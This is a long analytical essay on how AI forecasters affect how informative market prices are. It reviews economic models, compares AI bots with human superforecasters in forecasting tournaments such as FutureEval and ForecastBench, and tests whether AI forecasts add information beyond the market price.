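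These changes went in the same direction in all three training runs, but three is a small number. The loss of new information was less consistent. In a separate test of what happens when investors first deploy larger networks, Shimao trained two types of network three times each. Precision fell on average for both types, but for each type it rose in one of the three runs. The markets also hadn't settled when the 44% was measured. The networks' trading rules kept changing over another six rounds of retraining on fresh data.

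### Can an advantage in processing information last?

In Shimao's market, the reward for better analysis shrinks as more investors adopt it. Ellis and colleagues argue that traders who process information with algorithms can keep an advantage despite competition. The algorithm is a Chow–Liu tree, which lets each variable depend directly on at most one other. With three variables (the asset's value, a trader's clue and the price), it keeps two links and drops the weakest. If it drops the link between clue and value, the trader ignores the clue once they know the price. If it drops the link between clue and price, the trader uses both the clue and the price but counts some of the evidence twice.

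In the paper's example, five groups of traders each have their own clue, and the asset's value and the errors in the clues all have a variance of 1. Random supply has a standard deviation of only 0.01. In equilibrium, about 0.4% of traders use their clues and the rest just follow the price. With so few people trading on clues, even tiny changes in supply move the price noticeably. If the supply shocks become ten times smaller, so does the share of traders who use their clues, and the price stays as noisy as before.

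However small the shocks, the price never accounts for more than 69% of the variance in the asset's value. If traders combined all their evidence correctly, the figure would be close to 83%, the most that the five clues together can explain. A trader could profit from the information missing from the price. Knowing only the price leaves a variance of 0.306, and correctly combining it with one clue would reduce that by 9%, to 0.278.

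The gap narrows when there are more independent sources of information. With 100 groups instead of five, the limits are 98% and 99%. The bound therefore matters most in markets with few such sources.

Some of these traders learn from the price even when all the information is public and the price adds nothing. Suppose everyone sees two indicators that partly overlap. An algorithm that links both to the asset's value counts the overlap twice. The price is a noisier summary of the same indicators, but the algorithm can use it correctly, so a trader may do better by following it.

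The two models differ in whether traders can correctly combine the price with their other evidence. Shimao's investors can, at least in the main calculations, so they take full account of rivals' analysis once it enters the price and gain less by repeating the work. The Chow–Liu traders' algorithm allows too few links for them to do this, so some of their information is necessarily missing from the price.

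The results don't strictly contradict each other, since an upgrade in Shimao's market still has some value after the whole group has adopted it. Shimao changes how many investors have the better algorithm while holding noise fixed, whereas Ellis and colleagues reduce the noise and keep the algorithm the same. They don't test what happens to the advantage as more traders acquire it.

Shimao's assumption is probably closer to how AI forecasters work, because a language model can consider a price and a private note together. The benefit of upgrading also fell in the neural markets, where nothing guaranteed that the networks combined their evidence correctly. But Ellis and colleagues reasonably argue that although modern networks may have trillions of parameters, financial markets also generate trillions of prices, so even a very complex algorithm may have to leave out relationships that matter.

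### When AI advice discourages learning

Shimao's investors and the Chow–Liu traders receive their clues without having to gather them. In practice, someone has to visit the supplier to get the clue, and may not go if it is worth half as much as it used to be. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies a similar loss of incentive in a model without a market or prices.

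In the model, people need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. An investor, for instance, has to know how bonds work and how soon they will need the money. When people make the effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge, but nobody rewards them for that addition. AI gives them good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort. They may make better decisions today, but they add less to what people will know later.

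The shared stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge in one period, its precision in the next, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. AI advice reduces e. A smaller X then reduces e again, because knowing your own situation is less useful if you don't understand the general subject.

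This spiral can go all the way to zero only if people respond strongly enough to incentives. The critical elasticity is 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4%. When the stock is already very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 6, people's effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the stock, so it keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, effort only halves, and the stock recovers.

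Above an elasticity of 4, a community that starts with little general knowledge can lose all of it, and sufficiently accurate AI advice causes this collapse however much the community starts with. Below 4, general knowledge does not collapse in this way, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making AI advice less precise. They also consider improving how people pool what they learn, which raises welfare in every case and makes collapse less likely.

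The prediction of total collapse relies on strong assumptions, including, in the main version of the model, that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. If AI can generate some new general knowledge without human effort, the stock of knowledge can still fall a long way, but not to zero. The paper also cites evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined as people turned to AI for the same help. This fits the paper's explanation of why people contribute less, but it doesn't show that general knowledge has been lost.

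Markets also differ from this model because they pay people for some of what they contribute. Someone who discovers a fact can trade on it before others know, which also makes the price more accurate. This protects the incentive to learn only while the trading profit covers the cost of finding the fact. Someone who posts their research publicly on a forecasting site is closer to the people in the model, since most of the benefit goes to others.

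### From model markets to real ones

A simulated market allows comparisons that would be very hard to make in a real one. Shimao could change how many investors had the better algorithm while keeping everyone's clues and the supply shocks the same, then measure exactly how much private information reached the price. These comparisons are enough to show that better forecasts can make prices less informative about new facts, and to explain why.

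The fall in precision from 2.47 to 2.07 depends on the chosen accuracy of the clues, the amount of noise and the share of investors who upgrade, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be. Shimao varied such quantities in 180 versions of the market. In the 147 that reached a verified equilibrium, wider adoption always reduced the new information in the price, increased what people with the simple algorithm learned from it, and lowered the value of upgrading. The other 33 did not pass the checks for a stable equilibrium, so these results cover only markets that reach one. Shimao also assumed in all 180 versions that the clue and the payoff concern the same underlying condition.

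Shimao looked for similar patterns in real data, starting with forecasts of how American companies' earnings would compare with analysts' expectations. A simple statistical model used 14 inputs from accounts and past share prices, and a richer one used 54. Over 58,807 company-quarters from 2018 to 2025, adding the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

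The difference between the two improvements is statistically clear, and it persisted when the models used more recent accounts. This supports the idea that a price is more useful to someone who has done less analysis. But both improvements are small, and the richer model had more data as well as a better method, so the test can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

Across 55,740 earnings announcements, share prices moved much less in response to the part of the earnings surprise that only the richer model had predicted than to the part it had missed. Investors may have already priced in the predictable part. However, Shimao found no sign of prices drifting in the predicted direction in the weeks before the announcements, so investors may instead have thought that this part of earnings mattered less to the company's value.

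The other check used two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In 50 anonymised company cases, Shimao gave each model the company's accounts, its past share returns and a fictional private estimate of its next earnings surprise. Shimao then changed only the estimate, from −0.8 to +0.8, and measured how far the forecast moved. For each unit of change in the estimate, GPT-5.2's forecast moved by 0.749 and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.707, about 6% less. When the models were not given past returns, the gap was about 3%.

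The newer model gave less weight to the private estimate, as the theory would predict if it had learned more from the public data. Other results in the same experiment fit the theory less well. Both models gave the estimate more weight when they could also see past returns, although the estimate should have added less once they had that extra public information. In 20 earlier cases, Shimao secretly replaced the company's own returns with another company's, and most of the gap between the models remained. So the newer model can't have responded less mainly because it had learned more from the company's past returns.

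The earnings data and the language-model test can show that the value of a price or a clue depends on who is using it. Finding out whether AI trading has reduced the new information in real prices would take data on investors' behaviour before and after they adopted AI tools. Neither source includes a change in how many investors use AI, or a record of what real investors knew privately.

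## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

In the trading models, the modeller assumed how well AI traders analyse public information. Tournaments measure how well AI systems do this in practice. People and AI systems give probabilities for the same kinds of events, and the organiser scores everyone afterwards.

AI systems and people have to make their forecasts before the outcomes are known. A backtest, which tests a model on questions that have already been resolved, is quicker, but the answers may be in the model's training data or turn up in its searches. In a May 2026 review of the field, Metaculus distrusted several claims of human-level accuracy for this reason. In one backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, a system built by Phan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Its search tool may have returned articles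 written after the events. The system's forecasts also received a final statistical correction that the crowd's did not, and without it the system's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids these problems in FutureEval, a tournament for AI forecasters ("bots"). According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in the spring of 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on its platform, answered 99 of the same questions.

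The Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so both sides could use the latest news.

To compare the two groups, Metaculus pooled each into a team, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. It picked the ten bots for the bot team by their scores on the questions that the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The score on each shared question is

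100 · ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If the bots gave the outcome 66% and the Pros gave it 60%, the bot team scores +9.5.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
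| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave each actual outcome a 50% chance and the Pros gave it 61%. They would score −1.25 if the Pros gave it 50.6%. The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

The spring interval includes zero, so the Pros' lead could be luck. It also includes a Pro lead of nearly five points, so the result doesn't show that the teams were equally good.

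The next season's result was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, with a p-value of 0.935. Together, these figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer data could not have ruled out a six-point lead for either side. Chance could also easily explain the change since spring.

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four of them did. The top bot in spring, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 points on Metaculus's Peer score, while the Pros' individual averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3.

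Part of this gap comes from the rules. Each Pro could read the other nine Pros' forecasts before settling on a number, so each Pro's score includes some of the benefit of pooling, while the bots worked separately until Metaculus combined their forecasts. The ranking also adds up points instead of averaging them, which penalises bots that miss questions. One of the bots from the company Preseen averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but finished behind all ten because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because a ranking of many individuals is more likely to misplace someone by chance.

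Against the Pro team in spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight, since there were 63 yes-or-no questions, only 9 multiple-choice questions and 21 numeric questions with a continuous range of answers. The bots' better numeric score may also be partly due to how they enter forecasts. A program can send Metaculus a probability curve of any shape, while a person has to draw it by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers had used this to put spikes on whole numbers when no other answers were possible. Metaculus changed the format of those questions when it noticed, but programs can still enter precise curves more easily than people can.

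Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the language models and the research procedures around them improved. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, each of which runs a different model with one search and one prompt of about 30 lines. One of these bots finished in the top ten in most earlier seasons, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th, behind bots that did more research. The model still mattered a great deal. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or one of its successors.

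Seven of the ten best bots came from hobbyists. In a survey from the previous autumn, the makers of the 15 best bots reported spending about $1.40 per question. People who hope to profit from analysing public information therefore compete with individuals on small budgets as well as with specialist companies.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute tests new AI systems every two weeks on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and compares them with superforecasters who answered its questions in 2024. The benchmark has two kinds of question. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting platforms. One example is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with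 Russia. Entrants can see the current market price for each market question, so they can score well partly by copying it.

The superforecasters and the latest models have not forecast any of the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares them by adjusting their Brier scores for question difficulty. On market questions, the measure of difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10, and an AI system later scored 0.04 on questions where the market scored 0.05, the AI system would have the better raw score. But the adjustment would favour the superforecasters, because they beat the market by 0.02 and the AI system beat it by 0.01.

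This adjustment works only if market prices are about as accurate now as they were in 2024. If AI traders have made them more accurate since then, today's questions will look easier than they are, and the adjustment will understate AI systems' forecasting skill.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, and estimates both together. The superforecasters and the newest systems never answered the same question, so they can only be compared indirectly, through other forecasters that took part in more than one round.

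The institute publishes the results on a scale where 100 means perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for members of the public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a set of events that all then happened. Harford points out that both people and machines are much closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight.

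The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, based on tests of whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it would still fall at least this far behind 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These three results are weaker evidence of parity, because a system that was modestly less accurate than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of about 0.15.

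Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, because a language model can answer many dataset questions by looking up how often something has happened.

### Good Judgment's objections

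The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses, so it stands to lose customers if they believe a cheap AI system is as good. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human answers from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The company cites randomised trials by the Good Judgment Project, the university research project it grew out of, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

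Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these effectively dataset questions. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is much less data.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds an objection from a superforecaster who took part in one of the institute's surveys: if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Many have tried; Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August. Luck could explain a single system's lead on market questions more convincingly than it explains the 17 entries ahead on dataset questions, although some of those 17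 came from the same team.

The institute had already conceded much of this in its July announcement. It warned that the comparison rests on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In the other direction, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post objected that it compared a single language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any individual superforecaster. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

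The complaint about the old human baseline largely doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its Pros forecast the same questions in the same season as the AI systems, talked to each other and could revise their forecasts. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every season "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the margin fell close to zero in the spring and summer seasons of 2026. Good Judgment's doubts about the kind of question still apply, since FutureEval's questions are also about events that will be settled within months.

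Good Judgment offers some evidence of its own. In a Financial Times backtest on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, an AI system did about as well as the market, while Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The superforecasters gained very little by being certain, because a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064. Going from 92% to 100% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%, and showing that would take many decisions. Good Judgment also says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, but describes the sample as small.

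Collecting new answers from superforecasters would settle more than arguing further about the old ones. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still collecting human forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season on topics such as who will win an election in Nepal. A bot from the company Mantic came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, the best result for any AI system up to then, according to *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026). In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third.

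In early July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called Laertes led with 661 points, while Ben Shindel, one of the strongest human entrants, had 621. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots then held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

With so few questions, much of this is luck. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the standings partway through the summer. Two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while another leading bot had dropped to 40th. Rankings among all entrants can also overstate a forecaster's skill, because many people answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters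 of the questions.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, treats the Cup as an exhibition rather than a strict test. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. This information was public, but few human forecasters would have gone through it for a single question.

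He also says that AI forecasters can't open some web pages, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. A person who knows which pages AI forecasters can't open may still have an edge on questions that depend on those pages, until someone fixes the software.

### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

The July post on Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from the randomness of the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

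The Brier score makes the argument easy to state. If the best possible reading of the evidence gives an event a probability p, a forecaster who says f has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning given the available evidence, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and one who says 70% has an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. Nobody can expect to score below 0.24 without new evidence. If trained people are usually within ten points of the best possible forecast, a machine with the same evidence can usually expect to beat them by at most 0.01 on such a question.

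A machine may have more evidence, however. Suppose a careful reading of local reports in a language few forecasters know would move the candidate's chance to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Reading them would then improve a forecaster's expected score from 0.24 to 0.20, four times the gain from correcting the ten-point error. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right about a limit only if trained people already find most of the public evidence that matters, and the Ethiopian example gives some reason to doubt that they do.

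Alexander, the post's author, expects the trend to continue. In July he estimated that the best AI forecasters were at about 31 points on a Metaculus scale where the Pros were at 36, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would catch up in about six months and be well ahead by mid-2027. But he says he has found no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. He thinks a year will give a good idea of who is right and two years should settle it.

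Extrapolation has done well so far. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters led on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that the lead would disappear in November 2026. The institute announced probable parity four months before that date. The median superforecaster in its survey had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, although beating the superforecasters is harder than matching them. But both sides predict that the trend will continue up to the human level, and they disagree about what happens after that.

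Kapoor and Narayanan would be wrong if the bot team began to beat the Pro team by a margin that grew with each generation of models. They would probably be right if the bot team's score stayed near zero for several seasons while the same models kept improving at other tasks. The questions would have to be geopolitical, because the prediction does not cover share prices or temperatures. With the variation seen in spring, Metaculus would also need about 315 shared questions, more than three seasons' worth, to measure the gap to within two points.

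The result could still be hard to interpret because human forecasters, including the Pros, use language models too. If the Pros improve as their tools do, the gap could stay near zero even if forecasts have no ceiling at the human level. Testing a group of Pros who work without AI forecasters would help to show whether a near-zero gap comes from such a ceiling or from the Pros' improving tools. The word "meaningfully" is also ambiguous. A steady lead of two points is equivalent to giving the actual outcomes 51% where the Pros gave them 50%, and each side could claim that this supports its view. A bot lead of 20 points, as large as the one the Pros had in mid-2025, would be hard to dismiss.

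### What tournaments leave out

Tournament questions cover events that anyone can research. In terms of the earlier worked example, they test how well a forecaster works out A, the part of the value that public analysis can reveal, and hardly test knowledge of H, the fact that only one person knows. A Tesla employee could in principle enter FutureEval with inside knowledge of the quarter's deliveries, but the Pros qualify on their general forecasting record, not on what they know about any one company. Parity between bots and Pros therefore suggests that people have lost most of their advantage in analysing public facts, but it doesn't change the value of private facts.

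The organisers also remove most of the vagueness before anyone forecasts. Someone has to turn a worry about a new disease or a rival's plans into a question with a date and a source that will settle it. Good Judgment counts writing such questions as part of its work, but FutureEval and ForecastBench don't score it. De Neufville adds that a probability for one outcome is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why it is likely and what would change it.

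Conditional questions, about what would happen if someone took a particular action, are more useful for making decisions than traditional forecasting questions. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

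The tournaments leave out long-range forecasts because nobody can score them yet. The questions in the spring FutureEval season all resolved between January and May 2026. Skill at judging whether a company will file papers by March may not carry over to judging how a technology will develop over ten years, so equal scores on short-range questions don't show that people and AI systems are equally good at long-range ones. People and AI systems may also make the same mistakes. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 both top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but he describes it as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress every year.

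Finally, a bot could match the Pros every season and still have no edge over the market, because nobody in these tournaments trades against the forecasters. Bot makers compete for a $50,000 prize pool in each FutureEval season, and their scores depend on every question they answer. A trader can skip most questions and bet only where the price looks wrong, but needs someone to take the other side, and whoever does may know more.

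## Whether AI forecasters add to the market price or repeat it

A person and an AI system that both copy the market price will tie on any leaderboard, even though neither adds information to the price. To test whether a forecaster adds information, one can combine the forecast with the price and check whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone.

Suppose the price has an average Brier score of M, the forecaster has one of A, and the average squared gap between forecast and price is D. A mixture that gives the forecast a weight of w and the price the rest scores

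(1 − w)M + wA − w(1 − w)D

Lower scores are better, so for given values of A and M, more disagreement between the forecaster and the price (a larger D) improves the combined forecast. A forecaster that copies the price has D = 0 and adds nothing. One that is less accurate than the price can still add to it. If D is larger than the gap between their scores, A − M, some weighted average of the two will beat the price alone. For example, if the price scores 0.11, the forecaster scores 0.12 and they typically differ by 20 points (D = 0.04), an equal mixture scores 0.105.

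AI systems have probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but both could see a market price when they answered the benchmark's market questions, so the result doesn't settle whether either group adds anything to that price.

### What copying would score

The price that entrants see is ten days old by the deadline. *ForecastBench*, by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), explains that the organisers prepare the questions early to leave time for surveying people. Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, reanalysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and calculated what an entrant would score by submitting this old price unchanged.

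ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's own, so a negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market. The published index is

100 · (1 − √(C + average adjusted score))

where C is the average difficulty of all the market questions, 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The ten-day-old price has a Brier score 0.0076 worse than the price on the due date, so submitting it unchanged gives an index of 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

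These index values aren't comparable across dates. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. It fell because the newer questions were harder, which raised C.

### Does anyone beat the market?

Dominus tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Two came close:

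| | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 | 75.6 |
| Old price, unchanged | +0.0076 | | | 70.9 |

Without the correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might be about equal to it. Two of those 90 appeared significantly better than the market, about as many as would be expected by chance if none of them had a real edge.

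Dominus argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters can still be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi's system in July, and Good Judgment's reply had named the superforecasters. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because the institute chose them as its human reference before any of the questions had resolved. The institute named Cassi because it was leading on market questions, many of which also count in Dominus's test, so selection still lowers Cassi's p-value somewhat.

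The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions. Their Brier score on these was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, an improvement of 17%.

The count of 442 slightly overstates how poorly the entrants did, because the test compares them with the price on the due date, which is more recent than the one in their question set. An entrant who copied the older price exactly would have lost by 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions could have been among the 442.

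The "market" baseline also combines different kinds of forecasts. Of the four platforms that supply the questions, only Polymarket is a real-money market. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative pool people's forecasts, and Manifold uses its own currency. Beating the baseline would therefore not necessarily earn anyone a trading profit.

A forecaster who has seen the market price can still do worse than the price by moving it too far toward 50%. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the true chance is 97% and a model lowers a price of 97% to 90%, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0049. Dominus found that the average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, where there is more left to find out.

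### The same models with and without the price

The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 index points. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would have got by answering 50% every time. It rose to 68.1 with the price, still below the 70.93 they would have got by copying it.

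Most of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price. But they lack the research tools that the leading entrants use, and a system that can look things up should depend on the price less. The investment firm Bridgewater ran a similar comparison with its AIA Forecaster, which searches the web, makes several forecasts and uses another model to settle disagreements between them. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the Brier scores were as follows:

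| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. A model that was given the price but could not search did worse than the price, as did the institute's baseline models. With search, the system beat the price even when it wasn't given the price, and adding the price improved its score by only about two points on the ForecastBench index. But this was a backtest, so the searches may have returned information from after the forecast date.

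### Does a mixture beat the price alone?

Bridgewater also tested its AIA Forecaster on 322 prediction markets that resolved in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. It scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, so the system was clearly less accurate. But the best mixture of the two, with about one-third of the weight on the AI forecast, scored 0.106 and was more accurate than either alone.

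These figures and the formula above imply that the AI forecast typically differed from the price by about 21 points, so the system was not just repeating the price. The 95% interval for the AI forecast's weight ran from 12% to 47%, which excludes zero. But the five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide less evidence than 1,610 independent ones would.

Information from after the forecast date is a particular danger in this kind of test, because it would improve the mixture just as real insight would. Bridgewater's researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such information. On ForecastBench questions, they replaced the forecast with 50% wherever a checking program had raised five or more warnings. The system's Brier score worsened by 0.0007, much less than the 0.005 that the mixture gained over the price. A live test in August 2025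 avoided the problem. Without access to market prices, the system scored 0.100 on 64 markets, compared with 0.111 for the price, but that is too few markets to rule out luck.

Other systems put the price in the prompt and let the model decide how much to rely on it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system, BLF. After each search, the model updates a written summary of its probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. BLF combines five separate runs of up to ten steps each.

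Murphy compared BLF with a baseline that needs no AI. The baseline uses the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. On 200 market questions from two dates in late 2025, the price had an index of 81.5. BLF did 2.3 points better, but this could easily be luck. It was 0.1 points behind the price on the first date's questions and 5.1 ahead on the second's. BLF significantly beat the baseline over all questions combined because of its results on dataset questions, where the baseline used historical frequencies.

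An earlier version of Cassi's system scored 82.0 on the same market questions, half a point more than the price. Systems from xAI and Lightning Rod Labs, which each answered only half of the questions, scored slightly below the price. Without its written summary, BLF's main model scored 78.9 even though it had the price and could search, so having both evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them well.

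The best evidence that AI forecasts can add information to a market price therefore comes from Bridgewater's mixture, in which a fixed formula set the price's weight. Murphy's sample was much smaller, so a real gain of the same size could have gone undetected.

### The Federal Reserve test

In the Financial Times backtest on US interest rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market. A forecaster who copied the market would have done so too, so the tie alone doesn't show whether the system added information to the market price or repeated it.

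Good Judgment quotes the system's written explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, according to which it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, the system had listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that calculates probabilities from futures prices, as starting points for its forecast. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

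Superforecasters seem to have done better. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the Financial Times found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–2025. This comparison covers few decisions, because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year.

Good Judgment goes further and says that an AI system anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist a market's overreaction. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company chose this single case, which didn't include an AI system. Developers can also choose not to rely on trackers. Bridgewater blocked its system from the main prediction market sites in some tests, and developers could block access to futures prices too.

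### When the price is wrong

Giving the market price a lot of weight is usually sensible for someone who only wants an accurate forecast. But forecasters who do this rely on others to put information into the price, like the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model who read the price instead of paying for research. They will also be slower to correct the price when it is wrong.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, include this effect in a model of traders' beliefs. If the price is p and a trader's own opinion is π, the trader ends up believing

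λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is how much the trader learns from the price. Suppose a meaningless bet pushes the price from 50% to 55%, and an AI forecaster's own research still says 50%. With a λ of two-thirds, about the weight that the price got in Bridgewater's best mixture, the AI forecaster now believes 53.3%. It sees a mispricing of 1.7 cents per contract instead of 5, which may not cover the trading fee and the spread. If every trader has a λ of 1, the price never returns at all.

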